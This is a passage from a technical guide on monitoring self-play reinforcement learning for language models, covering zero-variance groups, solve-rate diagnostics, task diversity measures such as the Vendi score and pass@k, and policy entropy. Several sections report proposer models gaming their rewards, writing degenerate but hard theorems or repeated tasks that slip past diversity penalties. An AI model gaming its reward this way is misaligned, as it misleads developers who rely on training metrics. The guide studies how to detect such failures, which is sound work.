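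A second experiment gives better evidence that the lost signal matters. He, Sun and colleagues added invented reward values when computing the mean and standard deviation of zero-variance groups. This made every answer in an all-fail group less likely and every answer in an all-pass group more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 58.6% on MATH-500 without the change, 63.2% when they applied it only to all-fail groups, 60.8% when they applied it only to all-pass groups, and 67.2% with both. In a loop that rewards agreement, however, applying it to all-pass groups could be dangerous because it would reinforce unanimous wrong answers.

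No particular rate shows that training has begun to go wrong. Without the treatment, that model's rate was 0.40, yet training raised its accuracy from 31.8% to 58.6%. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a standard run on mathematics problems, 59% of steps produced zero-variance groups, rising from 54% early in training to 62% late.

A low rate can mislead too. When He, Sun and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, the rate fell from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy was highest at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5. Answers sampled at a high temperature vary more, partly because the solver makes more careless mistakes.

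The metric is still worth logging. Ghosh and colleagues recorded it at every step as `frac_reward_zero_std`, alongside the average standard deviation within groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging it from the first step because learning can stop while the other curves look fine.

### Noise and group size

The rate is noisy when batches are small. He, Sun and colleagues trained on eight problems per step. If the true share of zero-variance groups is 40%, the share measured from eight groups has a standard error of 17 percentage points. Averaging over 100 steps reduces this to 1.7 points if the true share is stable, so a moving average is much more useful than single readings.

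The rate also depends on group size. In one comparison, increasing the group from two answers to eight cut it from 0.52 to 0.20. *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that larger groups hide the problem. A task with a solve rate of 0.01 still gives a mixed group about 15% of the time when G is 16, so the rate can improve even if the tasks are no more suitable. Developers should compare rates only between runs that use the same group size.

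Judging individual tasks is harder still. A task that the solver gets right 31% of the time will fail all eight attempts about once in 20 groups. Chakma and colleagues classed a task as hard if its estimated solve rate was at most 0.1, then asked how consistent such labels would be if they sampled the same model again. They divided the number of tasks classed as hard both times by the number classed as hard at least once:

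| Answers per task | Predicted overlap between two sets of labels |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 | 0.90 |

These figures are specific to the model and problems tested, because the overlap depends on how many tasks are close to the threshold. But they show that a task moving between bins from one step to the next is weak evidence of change.

To get a reliable figure for one task, developers should pool all the answers into a single estimate. With 128 answers per task, pooling gave an overlap of 0.88, while splitting the answers into four batches and requiring a task to look hard in each gave 0.79.

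### When the solver stops varying its answers

A change in the solver can move solve rates towards 0 and 1 even if the tasks stay the same. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a loop that proves theorems in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks proofs. The loop began with 3,323 problems. For each one still unsolved, a proposer wrote a related but simpler problem, and the solver attempted both eight times. A third role, the guide, scored the new problem for relevance and clarity.

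The proposer's reward was the guide's score multiplied by a solve-rate reward. The solve-rate reward was zero if the solver never succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, it was one minus the solve rate.

They first trained the solver with CISPO, which uses the same group-relative advantages as GRPO. The policy entropy fell quickly, and the solver began giving almost the same answer every time. It therefore tended to succeed on all eight attempts at a problem or on none, so solve rates clustered at 0 and 1. The proposer earns no reward at either extreme, and it stopped learning. The projected long-run share of problems solved was essentially the same as for CISPO with no proposer.

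A different objective kept the solve rates spread out by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time. Entropy stayed stable, and the proposer learned to write problems of varied difficulty. Bailey and colleagues think the new problems helped keep entropy stable, so the proposer and solver may have supported each other.

The experiment does not isolate the cause of the difference, because the runs with the two objectives differed in their problems, their treatment of wrong answers and their learning rates. Bailey and colleagues expect that CISPO could also work with extra measures to preserve entropy. They did not measure how long the solve rates had been bunching before the proposer stalled.

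If the all-pass and all-fail counts rise together, developers can tell whether the solver or the proposer has changed by running the current solver and an earlier checkpoint on a saved batch of early tasks. If the current solver's solve rates are more concentrated near 0% and 100%, the solver has changed. If the two solve-rate histograms look alike, the proposer has probably begun to write tasks that are either very easy or very hard.

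### Mastered, trivial, wrong or impossible

A saturated histogram has several possible causes, and some of them are good news.

| What the log shows | Possible cause | Test, and the result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | The solver has mastered the tasks | Run an early checkpoint on them: it fails many |
| All pass | The tasks are trivial | Run an early checkpoint on them: it passes nearly all |
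| All pass | Wrong answers agree | Grade a sample against an independent source: many answers are wrong |
| All fail | The tasks are impossible | Look for a contradiction, an unstable output or a proof of the opposite: one turns up |
| All fail | The tasks are too hard for now | Sample many more answers, or use a stronger solver: some are right |
| All fail | The prompt or grader is faulty | Read the answers and try another prompt: right answers appear, or the grader has rejected some |

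For all-pass groups, independent grading should come first, because an early checkpoint's pass rate means little if the grader accepts wrong answers. Independent grading matters most when the reward is agreement, as in the unfiltered runs by Pu and colleagues that ended in unanimous wrong answers.

A solver normally masters a fixed set of tasks. When Bay and Yearick simulated GRPO on 6,000 tasks, the share of zero-variance groups rose towards 1 as the solver learned all the tasks. In self-play, the proposer is supposed to replace mastered tasks with harder ones, so a long rise in all-pass groups means that the proposer isn't keeping up. When Bailey and colleagues froze their proposer, the supply of useful new problems shrank as the solver improved. That solver still beat one trained without a proposer, but it did worse than the full system. The right response to mastery is to add new tasks,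 which doesn't require returning to an earlier checkpoint.

Trivial tasks look the same in the log as tasks the solver has learned to solve, so the early checkpoint is needed to distinguish them. That checkpoint would already have solved trivial tasks, such as programs that return their input unchanged. Held-out accuracy also helps, since it should have risen if the solver has mastered tasks that once challenged it.

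An all-fail group is weak evidence that a task is impossible. Chakma and colleagues examined 218 hard problems that had each earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. When the model later made 128 attempts at each, it solved 116 of the 218 problems at least once.

In formal mathematics, a solver can sometimes prove that a task is impossible. While preparing their data, Bailey and colleagues had another model make eight attempts to prove each statement and eight to prove its negation. They discarded a statement if the model proved its negation, because the statement must then be false. But a statement is not necessarily true just because the model failed to prove its negation. The strict filter for programming tasks, which runs each program twice, has a similar limit, because two matching outputs do not guarantee that a third will match.

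Impossible tasks may not appear as all-fail groups in a loop that rewards the most common answer, because some answer is always the most common and so at least one attempt earns reward. A question with no valid answer would probably produce low agreement at first, and could later become an all-pass group if the solver's guesses converge.

The prompt can also cause all-fail groups. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that answered 0.08% of school mathematics questions correctly with one prompt, which would make 99.4% of groups of eight fail completely. With a prompt that included three worked examples, the same model got 18.3% right, enough for about 80% of groups to be mixed. A format check alone would not have revealed the problem, since 63% of the responses to the first prompt had the required format. Many of them contained fragments of web code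 or just repeated the question.

### When few tasks are admitted

Many loops use the solve rate to decide which tasks the solver trains on, so developers may also log the share of proposed tasks that the loop admits. In the runs of Pu and colleagues, a falling share accompanied the best results, though it could seem to signal that the proposer has degenerated.

With the strict filter on, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training pool late in the run, yet that run reached the highest accuracy of any leak rate tested. The admitted share stayed about as low at leak rates up to 20%, where accuracy also held up, and rose only at higher leak rates, where training had collapsed.

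Pu and colleagues attribute the low share to the solver's ability, which left few proposals at a suitable difficulty, and the later rise to the solver getting worse, which brought more tasks back into range. Some of the rise may also come directly from a higher leak rate, which admits more broken programs. Whatever the cause, an alarm that went off whenever admissions fell below a fixed level would have stopped the best run and missed the worst ones.

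A low admission rate can mean that the loop is running out of new material, even when it has lost no ability. In a run with the strict filter and true answers as the reward, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new tasks. It rose more slowly until about step 440 as the solver reused old ones, then stalled. Loosening the filter did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

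### A healthy histogram of useless tasks

Tasks can have ideal solve rates and still teach the solver nothing its developers want it to learn. Bailey and colleagues tested a proposer that never saw the unsolved problems and earned reward only for difficulty. It produced many problems that the solver sometimes got right, but the solver did no better on the original problems than without a proposer.

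In another version, the proposer saw the unsolved problems but received no score from the guide. It eventually gave the solver far more solvable problems than the full system did, but the projected long-run solve rate on the original problems was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for the full system. That difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the projection, but the proposer's problems had clearly degenerated. More than 80% had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion was almost ten times as long. The problems were still hard enough for the proposer to be rewarded, so their solve rates would not have revealed the degeneration.

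## Measuring the diversity of tasks and outputs

Solve rates did not reveal the degenerate theorems in that experiment, although anyone who read a few dozen of them would have noticed the long chains of "or". Diversity measures partly automate this check. Shallow measures count repeated words, and deeper ones count the skills that tasks exercise or the problems that a solver can still solve.

### Words and embeddings

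The simplest measure is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of such sequences. If a batch contains 10,000 three-word sequences but only 4,000 different ones, its distinct-3 is 0.4. Common phrases recur more often in larger batches, so the score is comparable only between batches of the same size.

BLEU measures how many of one text's word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in another text. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set against the rest and averages the results, so a high value means the texts repeat one another. R-Zero uses BLEU to group questions with overlapping wording within a batch, then subtracts from each question's reward the share of the batch that falls in its group.

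Word counts don't detect repetition when a problem is reused with a different story. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits needs the same pair of equations as one about cars and motorcycles, but the two share few words.

Embedding distance can detect some of these cases. A model converts each text into a vector, called an embedding, and the distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The average distance over all pairs gives a single figure for the set. Paraphrases usually have similar embeddings.

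### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, converts similarities into an effective number of different items. For n tasks, let K be the n × n matrix whose entries are the similarities between pairs of tasks, with 1 on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

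Terms with λᵢ = 0 count as zero. Suppose there are ten tasks, and that duplicates have a similarity of 1 and different tasks a similarity of 0:

- If all ten differ, every eigenvalue is 0.1 and the score is 10.
- If they form two clusters of five duplicates, two eigenvalues are 0.5, the rest are 0, and the score is 2.
- If nine are duplicates and one is different, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325, and the score is about 1.4.

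The average pairwise distance can hide such clusters. It is 0.56 both for two clusters of five duplicates and for ten different tasks that each have a similarity of 0.44 to all the others. The Vendi score is 2 for the two clusters and 6 for the ten different tasks.

The score cannot exceed the number of tasks, so developers should compute it on samples of a fixed size. With a few hundred tasks per round, the calculation takes little compute.

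### Counting skills and strategies

Labels can capture what the solver has to do better than general-purpose similarity can. A person, a set of rules or a language model sorts the tasks into types. Developers then track the share of tasks in the largest types, or the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of tasks in each type. The exponential of this entropy is again an effective number, in this case of types. It equals the Vendi score when tasks of the same type have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.

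In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues took 200 R-Zero training questions from each of the first five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol sort them by type. Two questions counted as the same type if they had essentially the same mathematical setup and asked for the same kind of result. The five largest types made up 17% of the sample in round one and 69% in round five.

R-Zero's own penalty largely missed this. In round five, its BLEU clustering split the most common type into 22 groups. If a type makes up 44% of a batch and splits into 22 equal groups, the penalty on each of its questions falls from 0.44 to 0.02.

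Labels are also noisy. GPT-5.6-Sol took the questions one at a time and either added each to an existing type or started a new one, so the result could depend on the order. The researchers averaged over three random orders. Having a frozen model judge whether random pairs of tasks are the same type takes less compute. If one pair in ten matches, the batch is about as varied as one with ten equally common types.

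Small samples also make entropy look too low, by roughly (m − 1)/(2n) nats for m types and n tasks. With nine types and 20 tasks, the error is about 0.2 nats. If the sample shrinks during training, diversity can therefore appear to fall when it hasn't.

### Problems the solver can still solve

For the solver's answers, the deepest of these measures is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, developers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

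pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 77%. The figure for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Comparing pass@k at a small k and a large k shows whether accuracy has risen while coverage has fallen. Suppose a solver has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. After training, it always solves four of the problems and never solves the other six, so its pass@1 has doubled to 40% but its pass@16 has dropped to 40%.

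A large k also raises the scores of solvers that guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random answers give a pass@16 of 99%, so the test needs answers that are hard to guess. Pass@k also doesn't measure how the solver reached its answer. A solver that writes the same correct proof every time scores 100%, so developers who care about a range of methods have to label the method used in each solution.

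Labeling only the correct answers makes sense because much of the variety in a solver's output can come from mistakes. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) sampled 512 programs for each of 28 programming problems and grouped those that gave the same outputs. For one problem, the correct programs were only the 37th most common group. If training made all 512 programs correct, only one group would remain, so counting groups across all outputs would show a collapse even though the solver had improved.

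### Variety within a batch

R-Zero's penalty compares a question only with others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* describes two failures that this allows. The first is the local diversity illusion, in which every batch looks varied but the proposer can return in round three to the kinds of question it wrote in round one. The second is the surface diversity illusion, in which questions from the same batch differ in wording but require nearly the same reasoning.

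Some of their examples support the second point better than others. They present three wordings of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" as duplicates that BLEU might miss, but two of the wordings share a run of 14 words and have a BLEU of about 0.7, so R-Zero would probably have grouped them. A better example is a pair of questions about colouring a row of houses so that neighbours differ. The two questions have different stories, numbers and wording, but the same method solves both.

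To look past the wording, the researchers had a coding model translate each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, then embedded the program. They measured two kinds of repetition:

- Within a round, they averaged the similarity between all pairs of questions.
- Across rounds, they took each new question's highest similarity to any archived question and its average similarity to the whole archive, then averaged the two.

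In R-Zero, both measures rose steadily while the BLEU penalty fell. As a further check, GPT-4o compared each new question with its three nearest neighbours in the archive, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. The increase is more informative than the levels, which are probably too high because the prompt told GPT-4o to label questions duplicates if they used the same technique and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt.

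R-Diverse extends the penalty to the archive, uses the program embeddings for both comparisons, and takes 30% of the solver's training questions from earlier rounds. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | R-Zero near its peak | R-Zero, round five | R-Diverse, round three | R-Diverse, round five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
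| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse improved in every round with both models. R-Zero lost nearly all its gain with the smaller model but only 1.6 points with the larger one. With the smaller model, removing the archive penalty and the old training questions lowered R-Diverse's score to 49.6, and removing the program embeddings lowered it to 50.5. These results are good evidence that repetition contributes to the decline.

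How much it contributes is less clear. Li and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description for *Questioning the Questions*. Its best score in five rounds was 49.8, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero, a lead of 0.7 points. The original paper reported a lead of 3.5 points. The two teams' evaluations also differ, since their scores for the same untrained model are 3.6 points apart.

Repetition rose throughout R-Zero's run, so it was presumably rising before the smaller model's score peaked in round three. But a measure that rises from the start gives no natural point for an alarm.

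### Varied edits, few strategies

Surface variety can also hide repetition when a loop's score comes from running real code. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in which a language model repeatedly edits a training program and keeps the edits that improve an in-loop score. Although these loops are not self-play, their in-loop score can likewise rise faster than held-out performance.

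One study measured surface diversity as the average edit distance between the 20 most recent accepted edits. It also sorted those edits into nine kinds of change, such as changes to the optimizer, the architecture or the data, and computed the entropy of that distribution, called strategy entropy here. When the task was to improve the fine-tuning of a small Llama model, surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, but strategy entropy fell from 1.76 nats at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300. That is equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common kinds of edit to 3.3.

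By iteration 200 of a run on another task, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer's settings. One lengthened the warm-up from 200 steps to 220. Such edits touch different lines of code, so the edit distance stays high.

Strategy entropy gave little advance warning. On the Llama task, the difference between in-loop and held-out gains started growing almost as soon as entropy fell, from about 0.05 at iteration 60 to 0.17 at iteration 300. Entropy is still useful where held-out tests are expensive, because computing it requires only a description of each edit.

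The narrowing also seems to be partly causing the problem. He et al. favoured rare kinds of edit and rejected near-copies of recent ones, without using held-out data. Averaged over four tasks, this raised the share of the in-loop gain that carried over to held-out tests from 44% to 71%. But a loop can become more reliable without becoming much more varied. Undoing edits when a held-out test disagreed with the in-loop score raised the share to 67%, even though the number of active clusters of similar edits still shrank by 55%.

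### Comparing rounds with a fixed archive

Detecting cycles requires an archive of earlier tasks, but an archive that grows every round can cause false alarms. Suppose a proposer always draws at random from 10,000 equally likely types of task. With 2,000 tasks in the archive, about 18% of new tasks match an old one. With 8,000, about 55% do, though the proposer has not changed. This may explain some of the rise in R-Zero's cross-round repetition, because the archive grew during training.

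Fixed samples avoid the problem:

1. Save a random sample of the same size, say 200 tasks, from every round.
2. Compare each new sample with every earlier sample separately, using the same frozen embedding model and the same similarity threshold.
3. Compare two samples from round one with each other, to find out how much repetition to expect when nothing has changed.

If a proposer alternates between two kinds of task, each round's samples will differ from those of the previous round but closely resemble those of the round before that. Comparing new tasks only with an archive from round one would miss the repetition of tasks that first appeared in round four and reappeared in round five.

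The Vendi score can also show how much each batch adds to an archive's diversity. An archive of ten different tasks has a score of 10. Adding ten new tasks raises it to 20. Adding one copy of each archived task leaves it at 10, although that batch would also score 10 by itself. Adding ten copies of a single archived task lowers it to 5.3.

Yoshiyama and colleagues used a version of this audit in their loop, which trains a solver for one hard programming problem at a time on related practice problems that a proposer writes. They embedded the proposer's reference programs and logged the normalized gain in Vendi score from adding each batch to the earlier ones. The cumulative gain rose over training, which would not happen if the proposer kept writing near-copies. They also logged two other measures of the practice problems:

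- The number that the loop rejected as invalid fell over training.
- Their similarity in wording to the target problem peaked early and then declined.

These runs were healthy, so they don't show whether the audit would detect a collapse. Most of the improvement on the target problems came in the first ten of 50 steps, but the practice problems continued to diversify, which shows that growing variety is not the same as progress. The published curves also average over all 28 targets, so they can't show whether the practice problems looked different for the nine very hard ones, on which the solver barely improved.

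*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks by how the solver represents them. It trains a detector on the solver's internal representations of past training problems, and the proposer loses reward when the detector scores a new task as similar to them. This suits self-play better than a general text embedding, because a task needs to be new to the solver being trained. The paper reports that the method prevents collapse over many more rounds on mathematics and coding benchmarks. In the rebuilt comparison from *Questioning the Questions*, however, OCNR's best score was only 0.5 points above R-Zero's on Qwen3-4B-Base and slightly below R-Zero's on OctoThinker-3B.

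A drawback of using this kind of detector for monitoring is that the same two tasks can move closer together or further apart just because the solver's weights have changed. Developers who use the solver's representations should recompute the archived tasks' representations each time they take a measurement, and also keep a frozen early solver for comparison.

### How the embedding changes the answer

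The Vendi score depends heavily on the embedding model. Some models give even unrelated tasks a fairly high similarity. For ten different tasks, the score is 7.7 if every pair has a similarity of 0.3, but 3.2 if every pair has a similarity of 0.7. Scores from two embedding models are therefore not comparable, and neither score is a direct count of different tasks.

Which questions count as duplicates also depends on what is embedded. An embedding of the question text may place the questions about chickens and cars far apart because their topics differ, but an embedding of the solution program should place them close together. A text embedding may also place two questions close together even though a single word changes the method. For example, the question of how many ways there are to choose three people from ten is worded almost the same whether or not order matters, but the calculations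 differ.

*Beneath the Diff* found no loss of diversity in the text of the edits but a large loss in descriptions of their purpose. The choice of what to compare mattered more than the choice of model. When He and colleagues changed the summarizing model, the embedding model or the clustering method, the number of active clusters still fell by between 62% and 71%. The fall in entropy did depend on the categories, and was 0.42 nats with four broad categories and 0.79 with 17 narrow ones. The direction of a trend can therefore be reliable even when its measured size depends on the categories chosen.

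Before training, developers can test whether an embedding detects duplicate tasks. They can take 50 tasks and rewrite each one three times, once with new wording, once with new numbers and once with a new story. They can also collect 50 tasks that use similar language but require different methods. A useful embedding places the rewritten versions closer to their originals than it places the tasks with different methods. If it fails on new stories, for example, it cannot detect that kind of repetition.

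### Useful specialization

Diversity sometimes falls when training is not collapsing. A proposer may concentrate on a few types of task because the solver is still learning from them, and the solver can learn more from harder versions of a familiar task than from an easy task of a new type.

For example, the proposer in R-Quest, the repaired system from *Questioning the Questions*, earns reward for a question's difficulty only if a frozen model finds no question of the same type among K others drawn at random from the batch. If a type makes up a share p of the batch, each of its questions passes this check with probability of about (1 − p)ᴷ. For a type that makes up 20% of the batch, the probability is about 17% when K is 8 and 3% when K is 16.

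Doubling K from 8 to 16 made the training questions more varied. In round four, the share of questions in the five largest types fell from 30.0% to 16.8%. But mathematics scores were lower with K = 16 in every round measured. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter setting suppressed harder variants of recurring exercises. An alarm set at a 25% share would have flagged only the K = 8 run, which had the higher scores.

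Developers can distinguish specialization from collapse by running a frozen early solver on successive tasks of the dominant type. If its solve rate falls and the tasks are valid, the tasks are probably getting harder. If its solve rate stays the same, the proposer is more likely to be repeating itself. Held-out scores for each subject, along with pass@k, show whether the solver is losing skills outside the dominant type.

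### Varied but invalid tasks

Random text would score well on most of these measures, because they capture how much tasks differ, not whether the tasks make sense. Contradictory questions can also be new and varied.

The embedding can even hide the flaw in a question. R-Diverse instructs the coding model to infer the most likely intention behind a flawed question and write a program for that. In one example from the instructions, a question that mixes distance, voltage and time becomes a program that divides distance by time. Similarly, one of the house-colouring questions gives each of 20 houses a "unique" colour from a palette of 10, which is impossible if "unique" means that no two houses share a colour. Its program embedding would probably be close to that of an ordinary colouring problem.

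The validity of tasks may matter more than their variety. When Li and colleagues removed the novelty check from R-Quest, performance declined mildly over ten rounds but stayed above that of the untrained model. When they removed the validity check and kept the novelty check, performance collapsed late in the run despite the varied tasks. Developers should therefore check validity first, compute diversity only over the tasks that pass, and log the share that fail.

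### Measures that the loop rewards

A diversity measure becomes less informative once it is part of the proposer's reward. R-Zero's BLEU penalty improved as repetition got worse, and an embedding-based measure could fail the same way if the proposer learned to write repeated tasks whose embeddings are far apart.

R-Diverse's repetition scores improved, but they rely on the same program embeddings as its training reward. GPT-4o's verdicts are more independent, and the share of questions it judged to be duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. However, GPT-4o compared each new question with three archived questions chosen by those embeddings, so if the embeddings missed a duplicate, GPT-4o might never have seen the matching question. The rise in duplicates under R-Zero is cleaner evidence, because R-Zero's reward didn't use the embeddings.

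Yoshiyama and colleagues did not use their Vendi score to set rewards, filter tasks or choose checkpoints. Developers can still reward diversity, but they then need a second measure that the training loop never uses. This measure should use a different model and preferably compare a different aspect of the tasks, such as solution types if the reward uses text embeddings. Developers should also choose the pairs it compares independently of the first measure, so that it does not miss the same duplicates.

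## Interpreting policy entropy

Most trainers already log policy entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. It provides a measure of variety without labels, embeddings or a second model. Entropy falls in many collapsing runs, but it also falls in successful runs and rises in some failing ones.

### Calculating entropy

If the model gives each possible next token i a probability pᵢ, the entropy at that position is

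H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the logged figure averages H over many positions. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the entropy is 0.17 nats if one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. If all four are equally likely, it is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. As with task types, the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is about 1.2 for the sharp distribution and 4 for the flat one.

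The sampling temperature T affects these figures without changing the weights. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Distribution | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Flat (0.25 each) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Some trainers save memory by averaging −ln p over the tokens the model sampled instead of computing the exact entropy. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives formulas for both versions, which agree on average. For the sharp distribution, the sampled version gives 0.03 for 97% of tokens and 4.6 for the rest, so it is noisy over a few tokens but reliable over many. The two versions agree on average only if the trainer samples and logs at the same temperature. If it samples the sharp distribution at temperature 0.5 but logs probabilities at temperature 1, the average is 0.03 instead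 of 0.17.

Policy entropy can be averaged within each response and then across responses, or over all tokens at once. The results can differ when responses vary in length. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with an entropy of 1.0 each, and another has 900 tokens with an entropy of 0.2 each. The first method, which *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses, gives 0.6, while the second gives 0.28. With the second method, a few long, repetitive responses can lower the average even if the others haven't changed.

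Measured entropy depends on the choice of prompts too. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also tracked the entropy of the prompts themselves, which fell faster for prompts from the training domain than for others. In self-play the proposer keeps changing the prompts, so developers should also measure entropy on a fixed set.

Average entropy over all tokens can hide changes at the few positions that matter most. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however". If 5% of positions have an entropy of 2 nats and the rest 0.1, the average is 0.195. Halving the entropy at the 5% lowers the average only to 0.145. Also logging the average for the 20% of positions with the highest entropy makes such a change easier to see.

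### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, for an entropy of 0.50 nats. If training rewards the common answer and raises its share to 90%, entropy falls to 0.33 nats. Entropy rises to 0.61 nats if training instead rewards the rare answer and raises its share to 30%.

Cui and colleagues derived a general version for a simplified model in which each token's score can change independently. For a small policy-gradient step with learning rate η,

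change in H ≈ −η × Cov(ln p, p × A)

where A is the advantage and the covariance is taken over the tokens the model might choose. Entropy falls when likely choices tend to have high advantages. In their experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive, because the answers the models preferred were more often right. It was higher for easy problems than for hard ones.

In a loop that rewards agreement, entropy should therefore fall whether or not the most common answer is right.

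GRPO's limits on probability changes also affect entropy. It usually stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a fixed proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved, under certain conditions, that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, even when the rewards are random. Changing either limit is therefore likely to move the entropy curve by itself.

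### Entropy and reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, using reliable checks and no measures to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A simple curve fitted the relation between entropy and validation performance R:

R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, performance is 32% at an entropy of 0.6, 36.5% at 0.3 and 40% at zero. Performance cannot exceed b − a, because entropy cannot fall below zero.

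When fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, the curve also predicted performance over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. In these runs, low entropy was a sign that improvement was ending, not that the model was losing ability. An alarm set to stop training at low entropy would have done so when the models were near their best scores.

The fit does not show that lower entropy causes better performance, since both change as training proceeds. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, because studies with other models or with data from other policies found different patterns. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether entropy directly affects performance, and reports changes in entropy that contradict the covariance prediction once the limits on each update take effect.

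*Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 2026 comparison of training methods, gives a more direct counterexample. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the best method. The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy or by pass@64.

In self-play, a forecast fitted early in a run may soon be out of date, because the constants depend on the training data, which the proposer keeps changing.

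### Separate curves for each role

Entropy also falls in self-play. Chae and colleagues found that it fell more slowly in their 3-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model when the proposer was frozen. The rate of decline was different in a 7-billion-parameter model, but at both sizes the proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's throughout training.

The proposer is likely to have higher entropy than the solver because there are many reasonable programs to write but usually only one correct output to predict. Higher entropy therefore does not necessarily mean that the proposer is healthier, and each role's entropy is best compared with its own earlier values.

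Averaging entropy across both roles can hide opposite changes. If the proposer's entropy rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the solver's falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and each role writes half the tokens, the average stays at 0.5. The average can also change when neither role's entropy does. With the proposer at 0.8 and the solver at 0.2, the average drops from 0.5 to 0.32 if longer answers raise the solver's share of tokens from 50% to 80%.

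Developers should log entropy separately for the proposer, the solver and any overseer, and for an overseer that reasons before its verdict, they should also log the entropy of the verdict itself. If a 500-token response ends in a one-token verdict, going from complete uncertainty between yes and no to complete certainty lowers the response's average entropy per token by only about 0.001 nats. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that models whose entropy fell more were more poorly calibrated, so their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. If this also applies to overseers, a very certain verdict may deserve less trust late in training.

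The effect on ability was less clear. Chae and colleagues found that the trained models beat their base models when allowed a few attempts per problem but did worse with many. These losses were not statistically significant, so the fall in entropy does not prove that self-play had removed solutions. They studied one self-play system, and other loops may behave differently.

### Higher entropy with fewer solutions

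Self-distillation is a clear case where entropy and pass@k give conflicting results. One model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a correct solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the student's own answer. This resembles a self-grading loop, except that the model grades every token.

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this method, describe self-distillation as raising pass@1 from 71.9 to 73.4 while pass@16 fell from 83.6 to 78.5. The original study, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* by Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), actually compares two trained models, not one model before and after training. Both started from Qwen3-8B and answered multiple-choice science questions. Another pair started from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct:

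| Starting model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 68.7 | 75.3 |

For Qwen, the pass@1 difference is within the variation between the three runs, but the pass@16 difference is well outside it. The self-distilled model nevertheless had higher token entropy than the GRPO model. Guessing inflates pass@16 on multiple-choice questions, so some of the pass@16 difference may reflect more varied guesses rather than more solutions.

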